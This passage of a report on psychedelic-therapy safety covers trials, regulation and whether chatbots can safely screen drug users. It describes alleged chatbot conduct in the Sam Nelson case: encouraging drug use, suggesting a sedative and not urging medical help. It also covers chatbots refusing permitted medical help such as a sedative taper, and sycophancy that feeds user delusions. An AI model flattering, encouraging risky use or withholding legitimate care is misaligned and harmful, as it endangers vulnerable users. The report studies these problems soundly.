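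Serious problems can also arise long after the session. A 2022 trial of psilocybin by Compass Pathways included 233 patients with depression that earlier treatments had not relieved. Twelve had serious adverse events, eleven of them after one of the two higher doses. Three patients in the highest-dose group showed suicidal behaviour at least a month after the session, and none of the three had responded to the treatment. The doses are hard to compare with so few events, but the timing of the suicidal behaviour is a good argument for aftercare.

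For unsupervised use, the best-known source is the survey by Carbonaro and colleagues (2016), *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms*. They asked 1,993 people about their single most difficult mushroom trip:

- 39% ranked it among the five most challenging experiences of their lives.
- 11% had put themselves or someone else at risk of physical harm.
- 2.6% had behaved aggressively or violently.
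- 2.7% had received medical help.

Of those whose trip was more than a year earlier, 7.6% had sought treatment for lasting psychological symptoms. Three people appeared to have developed a lasting psychosis, and three had attempted suicide. Yet 84% said they had benefited from the experience.

Comparing these numbers with the trials doesn't show that supervision prevents most of the harm. Carbonaro's team asked about each person's worst trip, so the 11% is a share of worst trips, not of all trips. Their respondents also chose to take a survey about bad experiences. And trial participants differ from people who take the drug at home in several ways: they have passed a screening, they take a known amount of pure drug, and they have two professionals in the room. The evidence suggests that the combination of these safeguards is fairly safe, but it doesn't show which of them make it so.

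In the survey, people were more likely to have put someone at risk if they lacked physical comfort and social support, or if the dose was large and the trip long. This fits what trip sitters believe about setting, but people who trip alone may be more reckless or more distressed to begin with.

### Misconduct and the refusal of MDMA therapy

Most of these rules protect patients from the drug, but a trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) showed that patients may also need protection from their therapists.

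In 2015 a married couple treated a woman in a Vancouver trial sponsored by the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), the American nonprofit that led the development of MDMA therapy. Video of the sessions shows them lying beside her, holding her and pinning her down while she was on MDMA. The husband, who had no therapist's licence, later had sexual contact with her. She alleged sexual assault, and he said the relationship was consensual. MAPS publicly acknowledged the misconduct in 2019. In 2024 the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers that used data from the site, citing unethical conduct there.

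Two monitors were in the room and a camera was running, as the safeguards required. But a monitor is a poor check on their own spouse, and a recording protects nobody unless an independent person watches it. Oregon Health Authority's *Or. Admin. Code § 333-333-5120* bars facilitators from sexual or romantic contact with clients, their partners and their immediate family for a year after the last session. There is no reliable estimate of how common such abuse is, because it comes to light only when a patient reports it or someone reviews the footage.

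In August 2024 the FDA rejected an application from Lykos Therapeutics, a company that grew out of MAPS, to approve MDMA therapy for PTSD. The decision surprised many people, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, because seven years earlier the FDA had given the treatment a status meant to speed up promising drugs. Misconduct came up when the FDA's outside advisers met that June, and they voted 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The FDA's own objections were mainly about the data, and it required another large trial.

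One objection was that nearly everyone in the trials could tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, a problem called functional unblinding. Patients who know they got MDMA expect to improve and may report improvement for that reason, while those who know they got the placebo may be disappointed.

Another concern was that investigators had not properly recorded effects such as euphoria, which the FDA needs to judge the potential for abuse. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* acknowledges that it can be hard to decide which parts of a psychedelic experience count as adverse. The FDA's final guidance settles much of this by saying that investigators should record euphoria and hallucinations as adverse events, even if patients enjoy them and researchers think they are part of the cure (King & Spalding, *FDA's New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves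 a Path to Approval*, 2026). Comparisons of harm rates may therefore make older trials look safer than newer ones simply because their investigators recorded fewer effects.

### Does the therapy part matter?

According to the FDA's final guidance, the contribution of psychotherapy to any benefit from psychedelic treatment "has not been characterized". Yet much of the field's training and spending goes into therapy.

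The second large MDMA trial can't show whether MDMA needs to be combined with therapy, because nobody received MDMA without it. At the end, 71% of patients who received MDMA with therapy no longer met the criteria for PTSD, against 48% of those who received a placebo with the same therapy. MDMA therefore seemed to add something, subject to the doubts about blinding. The 48% doesn't measure the effect of therapy alone, since some of those patients would have improved anyway.

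The FDA suggests a factorial design, which would divide patients into four groups: drug with therapy, drug without it, placebo with therapy and placebo without it. Comparing the groups separates the effects of the drug and the therapy and shows whether they strengthen each other. Some practitioners dislike separating the drug from psychotherapy, which Al-Faruque notes was among the main concerns in more than 200 comments on the draft. King & Spalding point out that a drug that works without required therapy would be simpler to distribute and could have a broader label, which gives companies a reason to favor the design.

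Those trials will test whether psychotherapy adds benefit, not whether patients need supervision to stay safe. A patient might recover just as well without psychotherapy and still need someone there to stop them from walking into traffic. The FDA also separates the two, questioning what the therapy adds while insisting on two monitors.

### What rests on data and what on caution

The rule that someone must stay until the drug wears off has some of the best support, because researchers have timed these drugs' effects in controlled trials. Checking the heart and blood pressure is also well founded, because the drugs' effects on both are easy to measure, although the exact cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

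The evidence for the psychiatric exclusions is weaker. According to *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis*, the exclusion of people with schizophrenia, psychosis or bipolar disorder rests mainly on case reports. The exclusion also perpetuates itself, because trials that leave these people out can't measure their risk. The same review estimates that psychosis followed in 0.6% of participants in randomized trials. In older, uncontrolled trials that did include people with schizophrenia, 3.8% developed long-lasting psychotic symptoms. The difference is consistent with a higher risk for people with schizophrenia, and the possible harm is severe enough that excluding people on weak evidence is sensible.

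Almost everyone in the field believes that setting matters, but researchers have been careless about describing it in trials. *An international Delphi consensus for reporting of setting in psychedelic clinical trials* asked 89 experts in 17 countries what researchers should report, and they agreed on 30 items. Agreement on what to report doesn't show that any of the items makes a session safer.

The staffing numbers are based almost entirely on caution. No trial seems to have compared two monitors with one, or a physician 15 minutes away with one 30 minutes away, and a direct test would have to be very large. If 1% of patients came to serious harm with two monitors and 2% with one, a trial would need about 4,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than all the participants in the 214 studies that Hinkle and colleagues pooled.

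Chatbot makers can fairly say that nobody has proved that psychedelic sessions need two licensed professionals. But the reassuring safety figures come from sessions supervised by people, so they don't show that unsupervised use is safe.

### Ketamine at home

In practice, supervision of ketamine treatment has already been cut back. The FDA has approved a close chemical relative, esketamine, as a nasal spray for depression. Patients must take it in a certified clinic, stay under staff observation for at least two hours, and not drive until the next day.

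Telehealth companies apply much looser standards. A clinician screens the patient by video and prescribes ordinary ketamine, which the patient takes at home. The FDA has approved ketamine only as an anaesthetic, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for other purposes. Some companies ask that another adult be in the house, but a patient can agree to this and then not do it.

The largest favourable study is *At-home, sublingual ketamine telehealth is a safe and effective treatment for moderate to severe anxiety and depression* (Hull et al., 2022). Among 1,247 patients, about 63% saw their depression score fall by at least half, and fewer than 5% reported side effects at any session. For many people the convenience and lower price may well be worth it. However, the study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for the company that sold the treatment. Patients also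 reported their own side effects, and a patient who was alone and heavily sedated may not remember what went wrong.

In 2023 the FDA warned about patients taking ketamine from compounding pharmacies, which prepare drugs to order, at home without medical monitoring. It described a patient who took such a product for PTSD and whose breathing slowed dangerously. Two hours of monitoring in a clinic would catch this kind of emergency, but a chatbot that responds only when the user sends a message would probably miss it.

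At-home ketamine treatment keeps some screening but drops most of the observation. Most patients appear to do well, which suggests that many sessions would go fine without a monitor. But supervision is meant for the few sessions that go badly, and a satisfaction survey is a poor way to identify them.

### Where the applications stand

By late November 2026, the FDA had approved neither of the two leading psilocybin treatments. Compass Pathways announced on 9 November that it had completed its application for treatment-resistant depression (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). The application draws on three studies totalling more than 1,000 participants. Usona Institute, a nonprofit, is seeking approval for major depressive disorder, which covers many more patients. *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (Psychedelic Alpha, 2026) reported on 2 November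 that Usona had also completed its application, but neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed this.

Both had expected fast decisions because the FDA had given them vouchers that promised a review within one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Reuters then reported that the agency had shelved the voucher scheme, although a government spokesperson said it was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) concludes that a first approval in 2027 remains possible. Even after approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would have to loosen the legal controls on psilocybin before anyone could sell it as a medicine. MDMA therapy is also under review again, after Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, refiled its application in the summer.

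Even if psilocybin were approved, patients could not take it home from a pharmacy. According to Psychedelic Alpha's sources, Usona is working with the FDA on a risk programme that would govern how the drug is used. Esketamine's clinic rules come from a programme of this kind. Supervision will make treatment expensive, and Parrish (2026), in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, expects price and insurance coverage to matter a great deal. According to Rural Health Information Hub's *HHS* (2026), the US health department asked in July 2026 for comments on training, eligibility and follow-up, and on technologies that could expand access while keeping patients safe.

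## Can a chatbot screen people and give safe advice about drugs?

A chatbot can ask the screening questions used in supervised care, because screening happens mostly through conversation. But it has much more trouble finding out whether the answers are true, and it can't stop anyone who ignores its advice.

### What screening looks for

A contraindication is a condition or medicine that makes a drug or treatment unsafe for a particular person. For psychedelics, clinicians worry most about psychosis and bipolar disorder. They ask about close relatives as well as the patient, because both illnesses run in families and a young adult at high risk may not have had a first episode yet.

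A healthy heart normally copes with the rise in pulse and blood pressure that these drugs cause, but the strain can be dangerous for someone with narrowed arteries or an irregular heartbeat.

Some medicines also interact badly with these drugs. People who took LSD or psilocybin while on lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, have reported seizures. Most of these reports are online posts by users, so the true rate is unknown, but a seizure is serious enough to justify the rule. Certain older antidepressants can cause serotonin syndrome when combined with MDMA. Newer ones tend to weaken psilocybin's effects, so people may be tempted to stop their treatment suddenly or take more psilocybin.

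Current suicidal thoughts are a warning sign because a psychedelic can deepen despair, and because a patient who was counting on the treatment may feel worse if it fails. Clinicians also need to know whether the person will be alone. Boston University (2026) lists using alone and mixing substances among the known risk factors for overdose. After an opioid overdose, there are often minutes or hours to give naloxone, but there may be only seconds if the drug was fentanyl, a very strong opioid that contaminates some street drugs.

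### The Ontario studies of psychosis and mania

The rule against giving psychedelics to people with a history of psychosis rests mainly on case reports, but a much larger study has now examined a related question. In *Emergency Department Visits Involving Hallucinogen Use and Risk of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2024) used health records from 9.2 million people in Ontario, Canada, with no history of psychosis. Of these, 5,217 had made an emergency visit involving hallucinogens. Within three years, 4.0% of this group were diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, compared with 0.15% of the general population.

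The visitors' risk was 21 times as high when adjusted only for age and sex, but 3.5 times as high when also adjusted for other drug use and mental health problems. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences that existed before the visit. The visitors' risk was 4.7 times that of people whose emergency visit involved alcohol, but 1.5 times that of people whose visit involved cannabis.

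*Hospital-based care for hallucinogens and risk of mania and bipolar disorder* (Myran, MacDonald-Spracklin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. Of 7,285 people who had needed hospital or emergency care involving hallucinogens, 1.43% needed care for mania within three years, compared with 0.06% of people of the same age and sex. After adjustment, their risk was about six times as high, but no higher than that of people who had needed care involving cannabis.

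Neither study can show that the drugs caused the illness. The mania study had no data on family history, genes or childhood trauma, any of which could make both a bad reaction and later illness more likely. Some people may also have taken hallucinogens to relieve early symptoms of an undiagnosed illness. Doctors may also notice an existing illness during an emergency visit. The diagnostic codes mostly don't identify the drug, so LSD and ketamine are grouped together.

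It would also be a mistake to tell every psychedelic user that they have a 4% chance of schizophrenia. In the LSD survey described earlier, only about one user in a hundred sought emergency treatment in a year, and people who seek it are probably more vulnerable than other users.

The schizophrenia study doesn't directly test the usual exclusion either, because it left out everyone who had already had psychosis. It does suggest that a screener could usefully also ask whether a hallucinogen has ever put the person in hospital. Marco Solmi, one of its authors, says in Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Psychedelic use linked to increased risk of schizophrenia, study finds* that trials need to identify who is at risk of such emergencies.

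Older research also points to existing vulnerability. *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis* describes a 1974 study in which patients with schizophrenia who had used drugs fell ill about four years earlier than those who had not. The drugs may have caused the illness to start earlier, or people whose illness starts young may be more drawn to drugs.

### What a chatbot can't check

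A clinician can look up a patient's prescriptions and past admissions, but most chatbots have only what the user types. Many people don't know the name of their heart condition or why an uncle spent months in hospital. A chatbot also can't measure blood pressure, run a heart tracing or test the drug, and even accurate advice about psilocybin won't help someone whose capsule contains something else.

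Clinicians sometimes speak to a relative too. This matters most in mania, because a manic person often feels wonderful and sees nothing wrong, while their partner may know they haven't slept for four days.

Most importantly, a trial team can withhold the drug from a volunteer who fails the screening, whereas a chatbot's user may already have it. The user can also change their answers until they get the reply they want. WHMI reports that when ChatGPT warned Sam Nelson, a Californian teenager, against combining two drugs, he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount" and asked again.

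### How accurate chatbots are about drugs

Chatbots can answer many questions about drugs correctly, but their accuracy is uneven. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,160 questions and marked the answers against sources on harm reduction, which means making drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway. Most of the questions were about whether something was safe. Ten models got between 82% and 89% of these right, and the other got 59%.

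The models' mistakes leaned towards caution. Of the things GPT-4.1 called safe, 96% were safe according to the sources, but it also labelled as unsafe 22% of the things the sources listed as safe. The models did far worse on quantities such as doses and timings, where accuracy was often below 60% even when the marking allowed some error. They usually overrated the danger of mixing drugs, but one model described a combination that the sources label "Dangerous" as low risk under medical supervision, which someone at home wouldn't have.

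Giving the models relevant passages from the harm-reduction sources raised the best score on the safety questions to 95%. The models no longer severely underestimated the risks of mixing drugs, but they mildly underestimated them more often. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

A chatbot's advice about drugs can sound pleasant and confident and still be wrong. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes a 2024 study, co-written by Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health, that gave chatbots questions from Reddit recovery forums. Clinicians often rated the answers as warm and of high quality, but some answers endorsed detoxing at home when medical supervision is essential.

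Even accurate chatbots don't always help the people using them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots on their own identified the medical condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used them did no better than a control group.

Real users may also fail to ask about what puts them in danger. A better test would hide the problem in an ordinary consultation. *RxSafeBench* (2025) does this for medicines, using 2,443 simulated cases.

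### Training a model to interview psychiatric patients

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most thorough test so far of whether a model can draw out what a patient hasn't volunteered. The team, led by Google researchers, had a small Gemini model practise on simulated patients. Another model graded each conversation, and training reinforced the behaviour that earned high marks.

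To test the trained model, 32 psychiatrists acted as patients in 120 text conversations, half with that model and half with the original. They held back important facts until they trusted the model or were asked the right question. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them, and preferred the trained model in 46 of 60 matched pairs.

The team also ran 127 interviews with simulated patients and another 256 with simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, for example by hiding a crisis behind a minor complaint.

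| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses rated appropriate (psychiatrists as patients) | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Treatment advice appropriate and comprehensive (psychiatrists as patients) | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| At least one critical question missed (simulated patients) | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Unsafe treatment recommended (difficult simulated patients) | 6.2% | 0.8% |
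| Warning sign of serious harm missed (difficult simulated patients) | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Life-threatening crisis not sent to urgent care (difficult simulated patients) | 30.5% | 12.9% |

These large improvements suggest that developers can train a model to screen much better than it does by default. But the study included no real patients and compared the trained model only with an untrained version of the same small model, so we can't tell how either would compare with a psychiatrist. The team wrote the last group of cases to be hard, so 12.9% is not an estimate of how often the model would miss a crisis in ordinary use, but it is still too high for a system working alone. A software filter can block a dangerous recommendation, but it can't detect that a necessary screening question is missing. Schmidgall and colleagues say that any clinical use would need direct oversight by clinicians.

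The improvement also required longer conversations. When psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model typically sent 60 messages, compared with 8 for the original. That length seems reasonable compared with the two or three hours of screening in the Swiss LSD trial, but someone who plans to take mushrooms tonight may not finish the conversation.

### The case of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. He had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for about 18 months. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, are suing OpenAI. Most public information about the conversations comes from their complaint and from chat logs that his mother gave to the news site SFGate.

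According to Filter, in November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much of a herbal drug would give him a strong high, adding that he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and suggested he talk to a health professional. It was still refusing such questions in April 2024.

The complaint alleges that this changed the next month, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules directed the model to inform people about drug use without trying to change their minds or sounding "preachy" (PPC Land, 2026). ChatGPT allegedly began to weigh the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, and to tailor its advice to Nelson's weight and tolerance. Its memory feature recorded that he had a "severe" substance use disorder. His parents say ChatGPT used this information to personalize its drug advice when it should have referred him to professional help.

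ChatGPT also allegedly offered to make playlists to set Nelson's mood, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In one exchange SFGate published, it wrote "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode" and recommended that he take more next time. The complaint says it quickly backed down when he objected even mildly to its advice.

In May 2025 Nelson told his mother about his drug use, and they agreed on a treatment plan at a clinic. She found him dead the next day. The complaint alleges that in his last hours he told ChatGPT a drug had made him feel sick, and that it suggested a prescription sedative as one of his "best moves right now". It had said earlier in the conversation that mixing sedatives was "how people stop breathing". His symptoms then got worse, with blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing. ChatGPT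 offered to "troubleshoot further" and didn't tell him to get medical help. He had also drunk alcohol, and the complaint says the mixture probably slowed his breathing until he suffocated.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) that today's safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide users to real-world help. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. None of this addresses what GPT-4o allegedly told Nelson.

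His parents filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 May 2026, and it also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They want damages, a pause to ChatGPT Health, and built-in refusals of questions about illicit drugs. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on their claims. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, reports in its *Case Update* that California has grouped several lawsuits over GPT-4o into one San Francisco proceeding, but it is unclear whether this one is among them.

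The public has seen only excerpts from about 18 months of conversations, mostly chosen by people who blame OpenAI, and no one can know whether Nelson would have taken the same substances without ChatGPT. But if the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT had already given the right warning, so the problem wasn't a lack of information. A test like HRIPBench, which asks one question at a time, would have marked that warning as correct without covering the advice that followed.

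### Should chatbots refuse to discuss drug use?

One argument for refusing is that any advice on using drugs makes drug use look normal and manageable, and so encourages it. The alleged replies to Nelson are a good example of encouragement, but they went far beyond plain warnings. Needle exchanges faced the same objection, and research has generally found that they don't increase drug use. There seems to be no comparable research on chatbots.

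Many harm-reduction workers think refusal is the greater danger. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026) calls a blanket refusal "an abdication that drives patients toward less reliable sources". It points out that American doctors can't prescribe drugs such as LSD, but may advise patients who use them on reducing the risks.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence on where people go after a refusal. Some may end up on a bad forum. Others may find one of the public harm-reduction guides that Wang and colleagues used as their answer key, and by that measure the guide is more accurate than a chatbot. Nelson kept going back to ChatGPT, and its early refusals don't seem to have stopped him from using drugs.

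There is better evidence that refusing can leave people in danger. Gringras wrote 60 medical scenarios. Caution was correct in six and might conflict with good care in the other 54. In one of the 54, a patient has ten days of a sedative left and can't find a doctor to renew it, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for cutting down, though it warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it provided a schedule every time.

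Across five models, answers to patients left out more than answers to doctors, but the average gap was only 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.22 when a second AI judge scored the answers. The second judge also found no harm from omissions in 87% of the answers that the first had marked down. Two physicians agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, though the sedative case shows that it exists.

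A lawsuit filed in October 2026 illustrates the opposite risk. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The patient in Gringras's scenario was about to run out of pills whatever the chatbot did, but someone who still has a supply usually needs a doctor to decide whether they should come off the medicine at all.

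Not all harm-reduction workers trust chatbots either. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that chatbots' replies need some human vetting. Filter also describes Drugbot, a purpose-built chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy. It won't discuss buying or making drugs, doesn't give detox guidance on its own, and directs users to human help if they mention signs of overdose risk or are injecting for the first time. The limits are sensible, but the description comes from Drugbot's makers and isn't evidence that it prevents harm.

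The Petrie-Flom Center suggests separating questions that seek safety from questions that seek help with drug use. Explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl clearly serves safety, while advising someone how to hallucinate more vividly helps with drug use. But Nelson's first question was about both, since he wanted a strong high and didn't want to overdose. A chatbot could have addressed his worry about overdosing by explaining the dangers of mixing drugs, the signs of an overdose and the need to have someone with him, without saying how much to take.

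This division also fits the models' strengths, since they did much better on safety questions than on quantities. The drawback is that someone who is going to take a drug anyway may be safer knowing what a small amount is, and a chatbot that gives no figures leaves them to guess. But when the drug's strength is unknown and the chatbot's figures are often wrong, a confidently stated figure could easily be more dangerous than none.

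## How could a chatbot make an altered state worse?

Besides giving wrong advice about drugs, a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with someone whose thinking is already distorted. Psychiatrists have begun to describe AI-associated delusions, fixed false beliefs that develop or harden during heavy chatbot use, whatever first caused them. Few published cases involve psychedelics, but the suspected mechanism, the chatbot's agreement, might have an even stronger effect on someone who is tripping, because LSD seems to make people more suggestible.

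### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known account of how a chatbot could make an altered state worse. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In the chatbot version, the user voices an unusual idea, perhaps tentatively, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable and adds detail. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the idea more firmly in the next message. The chatbot's next reply builds on both that message and its own earlier agreement, so it has more to mirror with each round.

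The details a chatbot adds to a user's belief may do as much harm as its agreement. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe a man who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. According to media reports, it told him he had a "great eye" and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. A friend who simply agreed with him would have supplied much less new material. A chatbot will also keep going for as long as the user does, whereas friends get tired or irritated and change the subject.

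Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. A second copy played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, greater paranoia in a message from either side predicted greater paranoia in the reply. The link was somewhat stronger from user to chatbot (coefficient 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37).

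Two language models can therefore push each other to escalate. This is only weak evidence about people, since a model playing a paranoid employee may escalate because stories about such characters usually do. A real employee might have let the matter go and eaten with someone else. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that many aspects of their proposal are speculative.

The published cases look roughly consistent with the theory. Morrin and colleagues gathered 20 of them from media reports for a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary of that paper, the recurring themes were spiritual awakening, a conscious AI and romantic attachment. People typically began with ordinary use, drifted away from reality and eventually acted on their beliefs. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) also found persecution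 and conspiracy in the same cases. But journalists look for striking stories, and few of these people had a published psychiatric assessment.

### Why a careful user could still be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only gullible or ill people could fall into such a loop. The simulated user reasons perfectly, revising beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

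The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, they state one of the claims, with a probability that matches their current belief, and the chatbot responds with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks real evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents evidence for whatever the user just said. The user initially assumes the chatbot is impartial.

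Each piece of evidence is weak, only 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim it supports is true as if it is false. If the user has seen *n* more pieces for the false claim than against it, the odds they give that claim are 1.5 to the power of *n*. Twelve extra pieces bring the odds to about 130 to 1, so the user is more than 99% sure of the false claim.

In simulated conversations with an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened within 100 rounds. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, it happened in about half of the conversations, because whichever view the user voiced first tended to keep growing stronger. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

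Chandra and colleagues then simulated two obvious fixes, and each helped only partly. A chatbot that states only true facts can still choose the ones the user wants to hear, so checking each fact is not a complete defence. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were harder to mislead, but some were still misled. The simulation doesn't measure how often real people spiral, and real people, unlike the simulated users, can ask a friend.

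### What LSD might add

In a study published in 2015, a team at Imperial College London gave ten healthy volunteers LSD in one session and a placebo in another. According to New Scientist's *LSD's Ability To Make Minds Malleable Revisited*, about two hours after the injection the volunteers "thought along" with scenes often used in hypnotherapy, such as tasting a delicious orange. They rated the scenes higher on LSD than on the placebo. A difference at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time if LSD had no effect (p = 0.018).

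LSD did not clearly improve a simpler task in which the volunteers pictured things on cue (p = 0.11). The researchers took this to mean that LSD strengthens a suggestion only if the suggestion is long and detailed enough. Chatbots are very good at producing long, detailed text.

A second experiment suggests that people on LSD don't simply believe whatever they hear. In *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own* (Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues, 2020), 24 volunteers rated artworks, saw a group's ratings, and then rated the artworks again. They moved further towards the group's ratings on LSD than on a placebo, but only when those ratings were already close to their own.

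That might protect someone who is tripping from a stranger's wild claim, but it would help much less against a sycophantic chatbot, which starts from what the user already thinks and goes a little further each time. If the result carries over from art to beliefs, LSD strengthens this kind of gradual influence.

*The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* calls increased suggestibility a "replicated finding" and warns that it could lead to false memories or beliefs. There have been few replications, though. In 2022, *A neurobiological perspective on social influence* counted just three studies: the two above and a trial by Wießner and others with 24 volunteers, which also found an increase. All three used LSD, so they are weak evidence about ketamine or MDMA.

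One theory of why this happens is REBUS, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics", which *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics* links to brain scans of people on LSD. According to this theory, the brain normally uses its existing beliefs to interpret new information, and psychedelics loosen those beliefs so that new impressions have more influence.

In Chandra's model, someone who starts 99% sure that an idea is false needs 23 extra pieces of evidence to become 99% sure that it is true. If a drug lowered that initial certainty to 50%, 12 would be enough. This might help a depressed person give up the belief that they are worthless, but it might also make it easier for someone to conclude that a chatbot is God.

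The heightened sense of meaning during a trip can also make an idea feel like a revelation, which is harder to question. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* follows a man called Adrien through psychedelic rituals at Takiwasi, a centre in Peru. Suggestions from people he saw as authorities gradually shaped what he experienced and how he interpreted it. A chatbot with a shaman persona could influence a user in a similar way if the user sees it as a wise guide.

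All of this is inference, because no published experiment seems to have combined a psychedelic with a chatbot. Imagining oranges is also very different from developing a lasting delusion. Suggestibility could even help the user, by making someone like Peter more receptive to ChatGPT's reassurance that the effects will pass.

### Why chatbots agree so much

Chatbots are often sycophantic in ordinary use, so this risk doesn't depend on a rare malfunction. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which reported that popular models validated users 50% more than people did, including in potentially harmful scenarios. In Cheng's experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, and they trusted that chatbot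 more. The experiments involved everyday quarrels, not delusions, but they show that users won't reliably lose trust in a chatbot that flatters them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that users began posting examples as jokes. Three days later, it started to withdraw the update. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

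The episode is good evidence that a developer can make a chatbot much more sycophantic by accident, and that user approval is a bad way to detect the change. The update can't explain most of the reported delusions, though, because it lasted only a few days. Withdrawing it left the ordinary level of sycophancy in place.

### What is in the chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group. The researchers read the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". They had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message. In a sample of 560 checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

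Some of the main results were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.
- The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages.
- When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

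The last two percentages come from only 69 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

The paper reports that more than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, and elsewhere puts the figure above 80%. These figures sound worse than they are because one of the codes for sycophancy covers summarizing what the user has just said, which good therapists do all the time. That code alone applied to 36.3% of the chatbot's messages. Telling someone that their idea has historic or cosmic importance is much more worrying than summarizing what they said.

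Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic. Most of the messages came from conversations with the now-retired GPT-4o, but Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations too.

One of the 19 people talked to the chatbot about DMT, a powerful psychedelic, and about supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to create a church. Because discussing a drug is different from taking it, even this case provides little evidence about using a chatbot while on a psychedelic.

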